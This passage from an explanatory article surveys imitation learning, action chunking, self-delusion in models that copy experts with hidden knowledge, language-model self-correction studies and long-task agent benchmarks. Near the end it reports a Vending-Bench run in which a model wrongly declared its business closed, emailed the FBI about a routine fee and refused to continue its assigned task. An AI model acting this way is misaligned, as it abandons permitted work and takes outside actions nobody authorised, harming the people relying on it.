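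The general theorem covers programs that train on the logarithm of the probability they gave to the expert's action, as language models do. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the average loss is at most

8*R*·log(2*N*/*δ*)/*n*

where *R* is the largest possible total reward, *N* is the number of candidate rules and *n* is the number of recordings. Foster and colleagues also trained copies of a simulated walking robot and of a program that played an Atari game. Once they had put the rewards on a common scale, the copies' shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task.

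A program that errs at 1% of steps and never recovers still spends 37 steps off course. The theorem shows that more recordings can make such programs rare at a rate that doesn't depend on the length of the drive, but only if the expert's rule is among the candidates and the program uses one rule, or at least shared parameters, throughout the drive, as nearly all neural networks do. If the program learns a separate rule for every step, the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the length, the quadratic dependence on length returns, and DAgger can help. If the expert's choices vary at random, the number of recordings may again have to grow with the square of the length when every step counts towards the reward.

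The kart program probably failed the second condition, because a linear rule is unlikely to reproduce what the human was doing, however many laps it learns from. Foster and colleagues prove that when all the conditions hold, even a method that can query the expert, such as DAgger, has no general advantage over plain copying.

### Steering angles are never exactly right

A program that chooses among a few buttons can match the expert exactly on most steps, but one that predicts a steering angle will nearly always be off by some fraction of a degree. Every drive therefore contains a disagreement with the expert, and the argument about whole drives no longer gives a useful guarantee. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that copying can fail badly in this setting, even when the system being controlled makes small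 errors shrink over time.

A simplified version of their argument uses the control equation from the second section without the noise, *x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t)*. In one world, *a* is 0.5 and the expert applies *u* = −*x*. In the other, *a* is −0.5 and the expert applies *u* = *x*. In both worlds, the error halves in size at each step, with or without the expert. But a program that applies the expert's rule from the second world in the first multiplies the error by 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 at every step.

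If the errors in the recordings never exceed 0.001, the two experts' actions never differ by more than 0.002. Slightly imprecise data isn't enough to determine which rule a learner should copy. If it copies the wrong one, an error of 0.001 grows to 3.3 after 20 steps.

In this small example, the learner could play safe by doing nothing. The full construction prevents this by making inaction a bad copy of the expert. Simchowitz and colleagues show that, for some tasks of this kind, the copy's error in use exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The result holds for every method that learns only from recordings, including offline reinforcement learning, if the learned policy responds smoothly to its current observation and any randomness in it is the same in every situation.

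The result need not apply to policies that remember earlier observations, change abruptly or vary their randomness with the situation. It also need not apply to plain copying if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of situations. In worlds that amplify errors, however, no method that uses only the expert's ordinary recordings can prevent errors from growing exponentially in the worst case.

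Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated one of their difficult but stable systems. At first, doing nothing or acting at random produced larger errors than copying. Those errors soon stopped growing, though, and both strategies eventually outperformed every learned policy.

### Why looking less often can help

Many robots now use *action chunking*. The program observes the scene, plans a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, and carries out the whole chunk before it observes again.

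The learner that copied the wrong expert shows why this can help. It applies *u* = *x* in the first world, but it plans as if it were in the second world, where the error would halve at each step. From a starting error of *x*, it plans the actions *x*, *x*/2, *x*/4 and so on. In the first world, these actions leave errors of 1.5*x*, 1.25*x*, 0.875*x* and 0.5625*x*. After *n* steps without a new observation, the error is (1 + 2*n*)/2ⁿ times the starting error. Each new observation restarts the plan from its first action, which is the most harmful.

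| Steps in each chunk | Error after 12 steps, as a multiple of the starting error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 130 |
| 2 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.18 |
| 12 | 0.006 |

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. If the world damps errors by itself and the chunks are long enough, the copy's error in use is at most a constant multiple of its error on the expert's data, no matter how long the task is. The chunks can be fairly short, but the program must carry out each one in full. If it plans four actions and observes again after the first, it gets no protection, as the top row of the table shows.

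This is consistent with the earlier results on control, in which feedback with the right rule was essential because the world amplified errors. The copying program has the wrong rule in a world that damps errors, so it resembles the controller that reacted too strongly. With the right rule and *a* = 1.2, chunking does harm, increasing the spread at the end of a chunk from 0.1 for one-step chunks to 0.63 for eight-step chunks.

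A robot that uses chunks also has more feedback than the term "open loop" suggests. It observes the scene again at the start of every chunk. Within a chunk, a fast low-level controller usually corrects the arm towards the position the program commanded. Zhang and colleagues note that this inner loop is typically what makes the robot stable enough for chunking to work.

One method for worlds that amplify errors changes how the expert is recorded. Random noise disturbs some of the expert's actions during the task, but the recording keeps the actions the expert intended. The data then contain small errors followed by the expert's corrections. Some recordings must stay free of noise, because training only on noisy ones would shift the copy away from the expert's usual path. Unlike DAgger, this method never needs the learner to act during training. On a simulated running robot, it did about as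 well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert.

Stability may not be the only reason chunking works. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compared chunked policies with *delayed* ones, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. On a set of 90 simulated tasks, ordinary single-step copies succeeded 69% of the time, chunked ones 89% and delayed ones 94%. The improvement over single-step copies on these tasks therefore doesn't require observing less often.

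Lazzati and colleagues give two reasons why an old observation can be better than a new one. The human demonstrators often paused, for example after they reached a drawer handle and before they pulled. The picture stays the same during the pause, so it doesn't show when to start pulling, but a picture from before the pause does. Earlier observations also contain less of the copy's accumulated error. The wrong-expert example is consistent with the second reason. If that learner uses a reading from two steps ago to predict what the expert would do now, its error eventually shrinks by about 15% per step.

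Delay alone did not match chunking on some harder tasks. When a robot had to assemble a frame and hang a tool on it, single-step copies succeeded 28% of the time, delayed ones 52% and chunked ones 75%. A policy that picked a random delay at every step reached 72%. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that chunking works partly like an *ensemble*, a group of predictors whose errors tend to cancel out.

In the preprint *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, independent researcher Goyal (2026) tested whether robots' surroundings damp errors. In 12 simulated tasks, Goyal added a small error to one action and tracked whether the robot's deviation grew or shrank. While the robot finished its chunk, most deviations changed too little, or too unpredictably, to classify. Among the rest, more grew than shrank, which counts against stability as the main explanation. However, much of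 the growth came early, and Zhang and colleagues' definition of stability allows errors to grow before they decay.

Goyal also let the robot replan at every step after the error. This rarely made a clearly growing error clearly shrink instead, so looking more often doesn't help much if a program has never learned how to recover.

### The prize and the frog

A copy can also fail because the expert knew something that the recordings leave out, and more recordings of the same kind don't help. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. Someone tells the expert where it is, so the expert always opens the right box. A model trains on records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert had been told.

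As a predictor of the expert, the model works perfectly. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, it can work out where the prize must be:

P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

It therefore predicts the prize with certainty, and it is always right.

Now the model has to choose a box without being told where the prize is. It gives each box a probability of 1/2 and randomly picks box 1. If it then applies the same calculation to its own choice, it again predicts the prize with probability 1, as it would have if it had picked box 2. The right answer is 1/2, because a random choice carries no information about where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call this error a *self-delusion*.

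The calculation goes wrong because it uses *conditioning* where it should use *intervention*. To condition on an event is to treat it as evidence about its causes. To intervene is to set something from outside, which cuts its link to its usual causes. A low thermometer reading is evidence that a room is cold, but if you hold an ice cube against the thermometer, the low reading tells you nothing about the room. The expert's choice depended on where the prize was, whereas the model's own choice did not. Writing do(1) for the model's own choice of box 1, the correct calculation is

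P(prize | do(1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

The problem disappears if the model can see where the prize is, for example because the box has a label. The choice of box then adds no evidence about the prize's location, so both calculations give the same answer. The delusion also matters less when the model's observations nearly reveal the hidden fact.

### When a choice outweighs its result

Feedback within the task could plausibly correct the delusion quickly, because the model finds out whether it was right as soon as it opens the box. Ortega and colleagues tested a longer game with five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best but chooses it only 60% of the time, and picks each of the others 10% of the time. The model has to imitate the expert for 20 rounds without knowing which arm is best.

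Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and gets no reward. This should divide the odds that arm 3 is best rather than any other given arm by 3, because a failure has a probability of 25% if arm 3 is best and 75% if it isn't. But a model that conditions on its own choice also multiplies those odds by 6, because the expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it is the best. Overall, the odds double after a failure.

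A success multiplies the odds by 18, so pulling an arm raises its odds whether it wins or loses. In one of three runs shown by Ortega and colleagues, the model pulled the same wrong arm 19 times out of 20 and won only 5 times. In another it mostly pulled a different wrong arm, and in the third it settled on the best one. When the model treated its choices as interventions, only the results changed the odds. It tried more arms early, and in the last five rounds of three such runs it pulled the best arm 14 times out of 15.

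The model had a working feedback loop in both versions, but in the first, its own choices counted for more than their results. Clearer results would have ended the delusion. If the best arm paid out 95% of the time and the others 5%, a failure would divide the odds by 19, more than enough to cancel the factor of 6.

Ortega and colleagues propose correcting the error in training with a method they call *counterfactual teaching*. The model predicts the expert's action, then takes an action of its own, which is added to its record of the game. An expert who knows the hidden fact then reveals the action they would have taken, and training penalises the model if it gave that action a low probability. The model's actions in these games have no special connection to the hidden fact, so it learns not to treat them as evidence. To predict the results of its actions, the model trains on what really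 happened.

The procedure resembles DAgger, since an expert comments on situations that the learner has created, but it solves a different problem. A copy that already predicted the expert's actions perfectly would gain little from DAgger. This procedure addresses cases where a fact is hidden from the learner, so that even a perfect predictor of the expert is misled when it acts.

Counterfactual teaching needs an expert who is available during training. Ortega and colleagues leave open how to do the same with recordings alone. If the model opens box 2 where the recorded expert opened box 1, the rest of that recording no longer applies. A recording that starts with box 2 can't replace it, because the prize was in a different box that time.

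### The same delusion in text

Language models learn from text by people who often knew more than they wrote down. Someone who writes that a restaurant is serving tacos has usually seen the menu. If a model that hasn't seen the menu writes the same sentence, the sentence becomes part of its context, where it looks like a report from someone who has seen the menu. Ortega and colleagues begin with an imagined conversation in which an assistant says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a customer's correction that the restaurant is serving tacos, then returns to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again.

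*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a financial version. An expert trades on private information, and a model trains on the trades and their results but not on that information. Every kind of trade in its data led to a profit, so when the model trades for itself, it predicts a profit from any trade. The paper suggests that language models could make the same mistake by treating their own earlier words as evidence about facts they can't observe.

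These examples, an imagined conversation and a thought experiment about a trader, show that self-delusion follows from copying people with hidden knowledge, but they don't show how often current language models make the error. Chat software usually marks which passages the user wrote and which the model wrote, so a model could learn to treat the two differently. On-policy training might teach it to do so, because the model's own guesses are scored on whether they were right. But Ortega and colleagues warn that training will reinforce a model's delusions if its output goes back into its training data as ordinary text.

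A direct test would have to separate self-delusion from language models' broader tendency to be misled by their own earlier errors. Researchers could do this with guesses that are not errors when the model makes them. For example, they could tell a model that one of two sealed boxes holds a prize, ask it to choose a box, and then ask for the probability that the prize is in that box. They could then repeat the question but attribute the same choice to a person who had seen where the prize was. A model without the delusion should answer close to 1/2 in the first case and close to 1 in the second.

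## Language models that check their own answers

In *intrinsic self-correction*, a language model checks its own answer for mistakes and revises it without help from tools, other models or people. It gets no outside feedback on whether the answer was right, so any improvement has to come from better use of what its weights and context already contain.

### When a second look helps

A review can fix a wrong answer, but it can also spoil a right one. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability *p*. A review spoils a right answer with probability *α* and fixes a wrong one with probability *β*. Accuracy after the review is

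*p*(1 − *α*) + (1 − *p*)*β*

so the review helps only if (1 − *p*)*β* is greater than *pα*.

If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and then reviews its answers with *α* = 0.10 and *β* = 0.20, it spoils 7 of the 70 right answers and fixes 6 of the 30 wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0.69. The model is twice as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but it starts with more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones. If an outside test shows which answers are wrong, the model can leave the 70 right ones alone and still fix 6, which raises accuracy to 0.76.

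The condition gets harder to meet as models improve. When *p* is 0.70, *β* must be more than 2.3 times *α*, but when *p* is 0.95, the required ratio rises to more than 19.

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) works out how accuracy changes over many rounds. Let *α* be the chance that a round turns a right answer wrong, and *β* the chance that it turns a wrong answer right. If the model is given only its latest answer each time, and *α* and *β* for a question stay the same, accuracy on that question approaches *β*/(*α* + *β*) wherever it started. In the example this limit is 0.67, so accuracy rises if it starts at 0.50 and falls if it starts at 0.70. With a perfect outside test, *α* is 0 and the limit is 1.

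Experiments show a similar levelling off. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025), extra rounds of review didn't consistently raise accuracy, whatever the model's size. A model might correct a mistake in the first round and introduce a different one in the third.

### Gains that came from the answer key

Several papers in 2023 reported that language models could improve their reasoning by criticising their own answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) identified a flaw in the most striking of these results. The earlier researchers had compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the review as soon as the two matched. The models therefore never reviewed a right answer, which sets *α* to 0.

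Huang and colleagues repeated the experiments with and without this help. They asked each model to answer a question, criticise its answer, then answer again, for up to two rounds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on school mathematics problems and multiple-choice common-sense questions.

| Model and test | First answer | Reviewed with the answer key | Reviewed without it, two rounds |
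|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Even the gains with the answer key are weak evidence of reasoning. Each common-sense question has five options. If a program was told only that its first choice was wrong, and tried two of the other four at random, it would find the right answer half the time. That would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to what GPT-3.5 achieved.

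The common-sense score fell sharply because the model changed correct answers to wrong ones. The wrong options often look relevant to the question, and asking the model to look for problems may push it towards one of them.

Huang and colleagues found other reasons why published gains were misleading. Several copies of a model debating a mathematics problem did better than one copy answering once. But when both methods used nine answers, debate scored 83.0%, while a majority vote among independent answers scored 88.2%. In another task, the model had to write text containing a list of given words, but the first prompt had not made this requirement clear. When they stated it clearly from the start, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and the published review procedure reduced that to 75.1%.

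In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) checked the wider literature, up to May 2024, for the same faults. They found no major study in which prompting a model to critique its own answers improved them under fair conditions on general tasks. They list two exceptions: tasks where answers are unusually easy to check, and models trained for self-correction on large amounts of data. Models could usually revise an answer well if they received reliable feedback, so the bottleneck was producing that feedback.

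### Learning when to leave an answer alone

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes such training at Google DeepMind. Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% of a set of mathematics problems right at the first attempt, but only 41.4% after reviewing its answers. The review made 30% of the right answers wrong and corrected about 10% of the wrong ones.

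The first method, supervised fine-tuning on examples of successful revisions, mostly taught the model to change very little. The model got better at correcting a fixed collection of old attempts, but worse at correcting the new attempts it wrote as training changed it. The passive Atari networks had a similar problem, because their data didn't contain their own mistakes.

Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts deals with that mismatch, but rewarding only the final answer wasn't enough. A model can get the same reward by answering correctly the first time and repeating the answer, so this reward doesn't specifically train it to revise. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained in two stages. The first rewarded good second attempts while keeping first attempts close to the original model's. The second rewarded both attempts and added a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right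 one, with an equal penalty for the reverse.

The trained model scored 60.0% at the first attempt and 64.4% at the second. It now changed only 2.3% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers. Most of the benefit came from leaving right answers alone. If the model had still changed them to wrong ones at the old rate of 30%, the same corrections would have left accuracy at about 48%. On a programming test, another Gemini model trained in the same way improved from 52.4% at the first attempt to 64.6% at the second.

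During training, the model learned from an automatic checker that compared its answers with the correct ones. It had no access to the checker in the tests, but its weights retained some of the effect of that feedback. Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of revision, so the result doesn't show that further rounds would help.

### Newer models still gain unevenly

*Reasoning models* write out long working before they give a final answer and often go back over it. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight of them by tracking what happened to the first candidate answer in their working. Reflections that turned a wrong answer into a right one mostly made up less than 2% of the total. Final accuracy depended heavily on whether the first candidate was right.

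This shows that most of the checking after a model's first candidate answer confirmed an answer it already had. The models also did more of this checking on easy problems than on hard ones. Reasoning models may still correct themselves often, because they could fix many slips before they write down any candidate. On harder problems, the first candidate appeared later, after more working.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five recent models in a separate request to review their answers. Averaged across the models, review improved results on every test, a clear change from 2023. The size of the gain varied greatly, depending on how many right answers the review spoiled and how many wrong answers it fixed. The middle columns of the table below give these as shares of the right and wrong answers, calculated from the published counts.

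| Test and model | Right at first | Spoiled (*α*) | Fixed (*β*) | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 0.5% | 68% | 92.7% |
| Logic puzzles, Mistral Large | 34.6% | 6% | 50% | 65.0% |
| Hard reasoning with open answers, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80.9% | 0.5% | 9% | 82.3% |
| Hard reasoning with multiple choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 38% | 20% | 34.5% |
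| Expert questions with multiple choice, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 27% | 16% | 35.4% |
| Expert questions with multiple choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 77% | 12% | 13.5% |

Only the first three changes are statistically significant. The gain in the last row is easy to misread. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones and still scored slightly higher, because it had few right answers to lose. It came close to answering the questions afresh, and the accuracy condition is easy to meet when almost all the first answers are wrong.

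Stav and colleagues didn't compare review with a majority vote that uses the same number of model calls, so the objection that Huang and colleagues raised in 2023 still applies to some of these gains. The objection is harder to apply to the logic puzzles, where the models kept nearly all their right answers.

Stronger models may also make mistakes that are harder to find. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, against 22% for a stronger DeepSeek model, which more often went wrong in setting up the problem. GPT-3.5's correction rate reached 68% after three rounds, while DeepSeek's stopped at 20% after one. The difference in error types may explain this gap, but with so few models that is only a hypothesis. It does fit the small gains of the Gemini Pro models. If it is right, a better model has fewer wrong answers to fix and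 is less likely to fix each one.

### What a model can check without looking outside

The correct answer to a mathematics problem follows from the question, so a model that gets it wrong may be able to find the error with more computation alone. A model needs further information to tell whether its command deleted a file.

More computation helps most when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Suppose a model must find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,633. It may have to try dozens of possibilities, but checking the answer 89 and 97 takes one multiplication. A model that multiplies reliably will almost never reject a right answer, so *α* is close to 0 and even a modest *β* helps.

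Each logic puzzle in Stav and colleagues' tests lists conditions, such as "A is true or B is false", and asks for a set of true and false values that satisfies all of them. Finding such a set can take a long search, but checking one only requires going down the list. Across the many kinds of problem in their hard reasoning test, review helped more where answers were easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65). This figure is only indicative, because two other language models rated how easy each kind was to verify.

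A model can also check the parts of some answers separately. Kamoi and colleagues give the example of a request to name politicians born in New York. After listing names, the model can answer a separate question about where each person was born. This can remove wrong names, but only if the model's weights contain the right birthplace. If they contain a wrong one, the check will probably repeat the mistake.

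A model can also check itself because training has already exposed its weights to feedback, either through text written by people who knew the facts or through rewards for correct answers. A model that recognises a familiar kind of algebra mistake benefits from corrections made before the current task began. This knowledge is most useful on problems like those in its training.

### Mistakes that models notice only in other people's text

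A model may be able to recognise an error and still not look for it in its own work. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested this by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own output. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they had the knowledge to catch. The gap between the two placements appeared in most of the models and in both simple and complex tasks.

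Models often begin a correction with a word such as "wait" or "however". On one set of mathematics problems, they wrote nearly three times as many of these words when responding to a user's error as when responding to their own. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), which reviews the result for 14 open models, adding "Wait" to the end of the model's output reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

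The added word doesn't indicate where the error is, or even whether there is one, so the models must already have been able to correct it. *Self-Correction Bench* suggests that their training included too few examples of writers making a mistake and then correcting it. A prompt to reconsider can bring out the ability to correct errors, but it applies to right answers as well as wrong ones, so the accuracy condition still determines whether it helps overall.

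### What outside feedback adds

People can often point out issues that a model misses. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions that models made with and without a user's comments. In 1,000 naturalistic cases, a large model resolved 70% of the issues without the comments and 89% with them. A small model resolved 26% without them and 53% with them. The large model could evidently find most issues on its own, but it still left nearly two-thirds fewer unresolved when it had the comments.

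Other outside tests are less reliable than they appear. A model that writes a program can also write tests for it, and the harness can run both. The result of running a test comes from outside the model, but the model may have supplied the expected result it is compared with. If the expected result is wrong, a correct program fails the test.

*ExeCRE* (2026) found that existing methods for correcting code can wrongly flag programs that already work. In one case, the first program passed all the official tests but failed tests generated from an unreliable reference program. With one of the methods, the revised programs were less accurate than the originals after every round of revision. ExeCRE's method estimates how far to trust each generated test, and it triggered far fewer unnecessary corrections.

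A small rate of false alarms can cancel most of the benefit of testing. In the earlier example, the model got 70 of 100 answers right. If a test catches 80% of the 30 wrong answers and the model still fixes a fifth of those it catches, accuracy gains 4.8 points. But if the test also rejects 10% of the right answers and the model spoils half of those 7, accuracy loses 3.5 points. Accuracy then rises from 0.70 to only 0.713, compared with 0.76 for a perfect test.

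### Correct feedback that models don't use

If that model had a perfect test and each round fixed a fifth of the remaining errors, it would reach 97% accuracy after ten rounds. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested repeated correction under nearly ideal conditions. One model attempted a problem. If its answer was wrong, a second model, which had the correct answer and often a full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The first model then tried again, up to ten times, with all its earlier attempts and the comments on them in its context.

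The models included Llama 3.3, two versions of Llama 4, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning. Across nine kinds of task, they improved quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. Jiang and colleagues compared the results with the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the sound feedback. On a 2024 mathematics competition, the best models finished 15 to 25 percentage points below this target. That is only about five to seven of the competition's 30 problems, but the models also fell short on the larger tests.

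On the same competition, detailed comments raised Llama 4 Maverick's score to 73.3%, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But the comments didn't remove the plateau. When Jiang and colleagues had another model classify the problems that the Claude models never solved, it attributed 63% to 100% of them, depending on the task, to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Most of the rest involved faulty feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the classifications they checked.

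The failure is especially clear on multiple-choice questions. Ruling out each answer known to be wrong solves a four-option question in at most four attempts, but the models often returned to the same one or two wrong options.

Jiang and colleagues ruled out several explanations for this. Models weren't more likely to keep answering wrongly when they had been more confident in their first answer, when the subject was more familiar, or when the problem needed more steps. Different models also kept failing on different questions, so the questions alone can't explain it. Making the output more random barely helped. Generating 25 new answers and discarding any that the model had already tried helped more, but accuracy stayed below the target.

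### Repeating the call that just failed

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found a more specific cause in small models that use tools. When a *tool call* (a command the model writes for the harness to run) fails, most harnesses add both the call and the error message to the context. Gumaan measured how likely a model was to write the same call before and after this addition.

The study covered six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights. In a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars, Gumaan took a correct tool call, introduced a typical mistake such as a missing argument, and compared the probability of the failed call with those of the correct call and two other wrong ones. On average, the probability of the failed call among these four rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. When the models always chose the most likely next piece of text,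 they repeated the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, although they had never written it before the failure. The effect also appeared when three of the models repaired programs and received real Python error messages.

To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral note that the harness had recorded the call. This separates two effects on the logarithm of the call's probability:

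total change = effect of having the call in the context + effect of learning that it failed

In the office tasks, the total increase was about 17.4, of which 14.5 came from having the failed call in the context. Language models tend strongly to copy text they have just read, and the record gives them the exact wording. The correct call also became more likely, because it shares most of its wording with the failed one, but its increase was much smaller.

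The models had some ability to read error messages. In the program repairs, the message made the failed program slightly less likely, but copying outweighed this effect by a median factor of about 61. A longer, more helpful message made no measurable difference in the office tasks, but one that quoted the failed call made the model more likely to repeat it.

Deleting the wording of the call from the context while keeping a short description of what went wrong, as this explanation suggests, removed 76% of the effect. Gumaan then let one model with half a billion weights work freely on 24 office tasks under several harnesses.

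| What the harness does after a failure | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error message | 31% | 42% |
| Also tells the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Replaces the call with a description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
| Keeps the record but blocks the exact wording of failed calls | 8% | 42% |
| Deletes the failed attempt | 80% | 33% |

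Deleting a failed attempt from the context is a common recommendation, but it produced by far the most repetition. It returns the context to what it was before the failure, which removes the feedback within the task. A model that always picks the most likely text then writes the same call again. Some randomness in the output would make repetition less certain.

Blocking the wording clearly reduced repetition but did not increase the number of tasks the model solved. In one run, the model kept the same faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. In 18% of its actions, it wrote ordinary prose where the harness required a call, and no change to the record would fix that. Only the instruction not to repeat calls clearly raised the number of tasks solved, but its effect on repetition could have been due to chance.

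This study doesn't show whether large models behave the same way. The effect was weaker in the larger models of each family, and a line through the six results reaches zero at about 38 billion weights. When Gumaan left out one model at a time, that estimate ranged from 20 to 79 billion, and he rejects it as a prediction. Jiang and colleagues tested much larger models, which also returned to answers they had learned were wrong, but that experiment didn't separate copying from other causes.

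In the small models, the effect grows with each failure. A second record of the same failed call raised the call's log probability by 3.3, and a third brought the increase to 4.0. An agent that has begun to repeat itself therefore becomes more likely to continue, which matters most in tasks with many steps.

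## Language-model agents on long tasks

A language-model agent that runs a business may read thousands of results before it finishes. It needs those results to keep track of what has happened, and it must also remember the goal it was given at the start. It can fail at either of these tasks and still succeed at the other.

### Fixed plans and revised plans

Suppose a household robot has to put a clean mug in a cupboard. It could plan every step in advance: go to the shelf, take the mug, wash it, and put it away. If the mug is on the table instead, the second step fails and the rest of the plan is useless. A robot that revises its plan after each result can look elsewhere.

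The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines open-loop and closed-loop agents. An open-loop agent receives one initial observation, *o₀*, and carries out a sequence of actions fixed from the start, so its policy is *π(aₜ | o₀)*. A closed-loop agent's policy is *π(aₜ | hₜ)*, where *hₜ* is everything it has observed and done so far. One of the survey's open-loop examples is HuggingGPT, which plans its whole series of calls to other AI models from the user's request. The survey also calls training on fixed data open loop, but there the term refers to how the agent learns.

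Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compared planning methods while keeping the model, the tools and the limits on each run the same. With a fixed plan, the agent wrote out every step and followed the list without replanning. With a revised plan, it carried out one step, observed the result and changed the remaining steps if necessary. With no written plan, it chose each action based on the results so far. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

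| Tasks and model | No written plan | Fixed plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.0 | 55.6 | 63.3 |
| Household tasks, Qwen3.6 | 53.5 | 55.0 | 66.2 |
| Household tasks, Gemma 4 | 11.2 | 51.5 | 55.0 |
| Software repairs, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 38.4 | 37.2 | 39.5 |
| Software repairs, Qwen3.6 | 17.9 | 30.3 | 23.9 |
| Software repairs, Gemma 4 | 12.7 | 24.7 | 17.0 |
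| Websites, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 45.5 | 37.2 | 38.9 |
| Websites, Qwen3.6 | 33.2 | 36.4 | 31.5 |
| Websites, Gemma 4 | 31.8 | 29.0 | 36.4 |

Revision helped every model with the household tasks, where an agent often can't know in advance where things are. Elsewhere it helped in three of six cases. Oota and colleagues ran a fourth test on saved snapshots of websites, but an agent's action there doesn't change what it sees next, so that test can't measure the value of feedback.

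The comparison probably understates how much an agent loses by acting without feedback, because an agent with a fixed plan may still react to results within a single step. Even so, the first column shows that access to every result isn't enough. An agent without a plan sees every result but has to work out again at each step what remains to be done. Replanning can also make a good plan worse, just as reviewing an answer can make a right one wrong.

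DeepSeek achieved the highest score on the household tasks, 91.8%, with a method that carried out up to four different plans, each from a fresh start, and kept the best result. Much of that advantage came from repetition, since a method that splits each task into subgoals solved 96.3% when given three attempts. Both figures depend on being able to reset the world, which few real tasks allow.

In another version, the agent had a written plan in its context but could choose its actions freely. On the household tasks, it carried out the planned steps in order in only 22% to 27% of runs. It did so in 37% to 50% of runs with plans of four or five steps, and in 5% to 21% with plans of six or seven. These figures are rough because the automatic check agreed only modestly with human judges, who agreed no better with one another.

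An agent can depart from its plan without losing its goal, and it should do so when it finds the mug on the table and the plan expected it elsewhere. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that after one round of exploring and replanning, agents completed more of their subgoals, even though their new plans were less like human plans than the old ones.

### A simulated vending machine

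*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether models could run a simple business for a long time. The authors' company, Andon Labs, gave each model a simulated vending machine and $500, and charged it $2 a day. The model had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices, and direct a second agent to do physical work such as filling the machine. Another language model wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculated each day's sales from the prices, the weather and the day of the week.

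Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. The harness put the most recent 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) into the context and provided tools for keeping notes. The score was net worth, meaning cash plus the wholesale value of unsold stock.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 and o3-mini $907, while a person who tried the task once finished with $844. In its best run, Sonnet tracked each product's stock and average daily sales and found that sales rose at weekends. Every model had runs that went badly wrong, and in Sonnet's worst run it sold nothing and finished with $476.

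Most of those runs failed in the same way. After an order, the supplier confirmed the expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the model told the second agent to fill the machine, although the goods might not arrive until later in the day. The second agent reported that the goods weren't there. Waiting for the delivery email would have solved the problem, but the model looked for a larger fault instead.

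In its shortest run, Sonnet declared the business closed. The $2 fee was still leaving the account, which was good evidence that the business was open, but Sonnet interpreted the fee as theft and emailed the FBI to report a financial crime. When the harness prompted it to continue its mission, it replied that no business existed to operate.

Gemini 2.0 Flash also declared that its business had failed, but more than 800 messages later it noticed that a delivery email was dated after its attempt to fill the machine. It tried again and made some sales. It had read that email before, so it recovered by reinterpreting information it already had.

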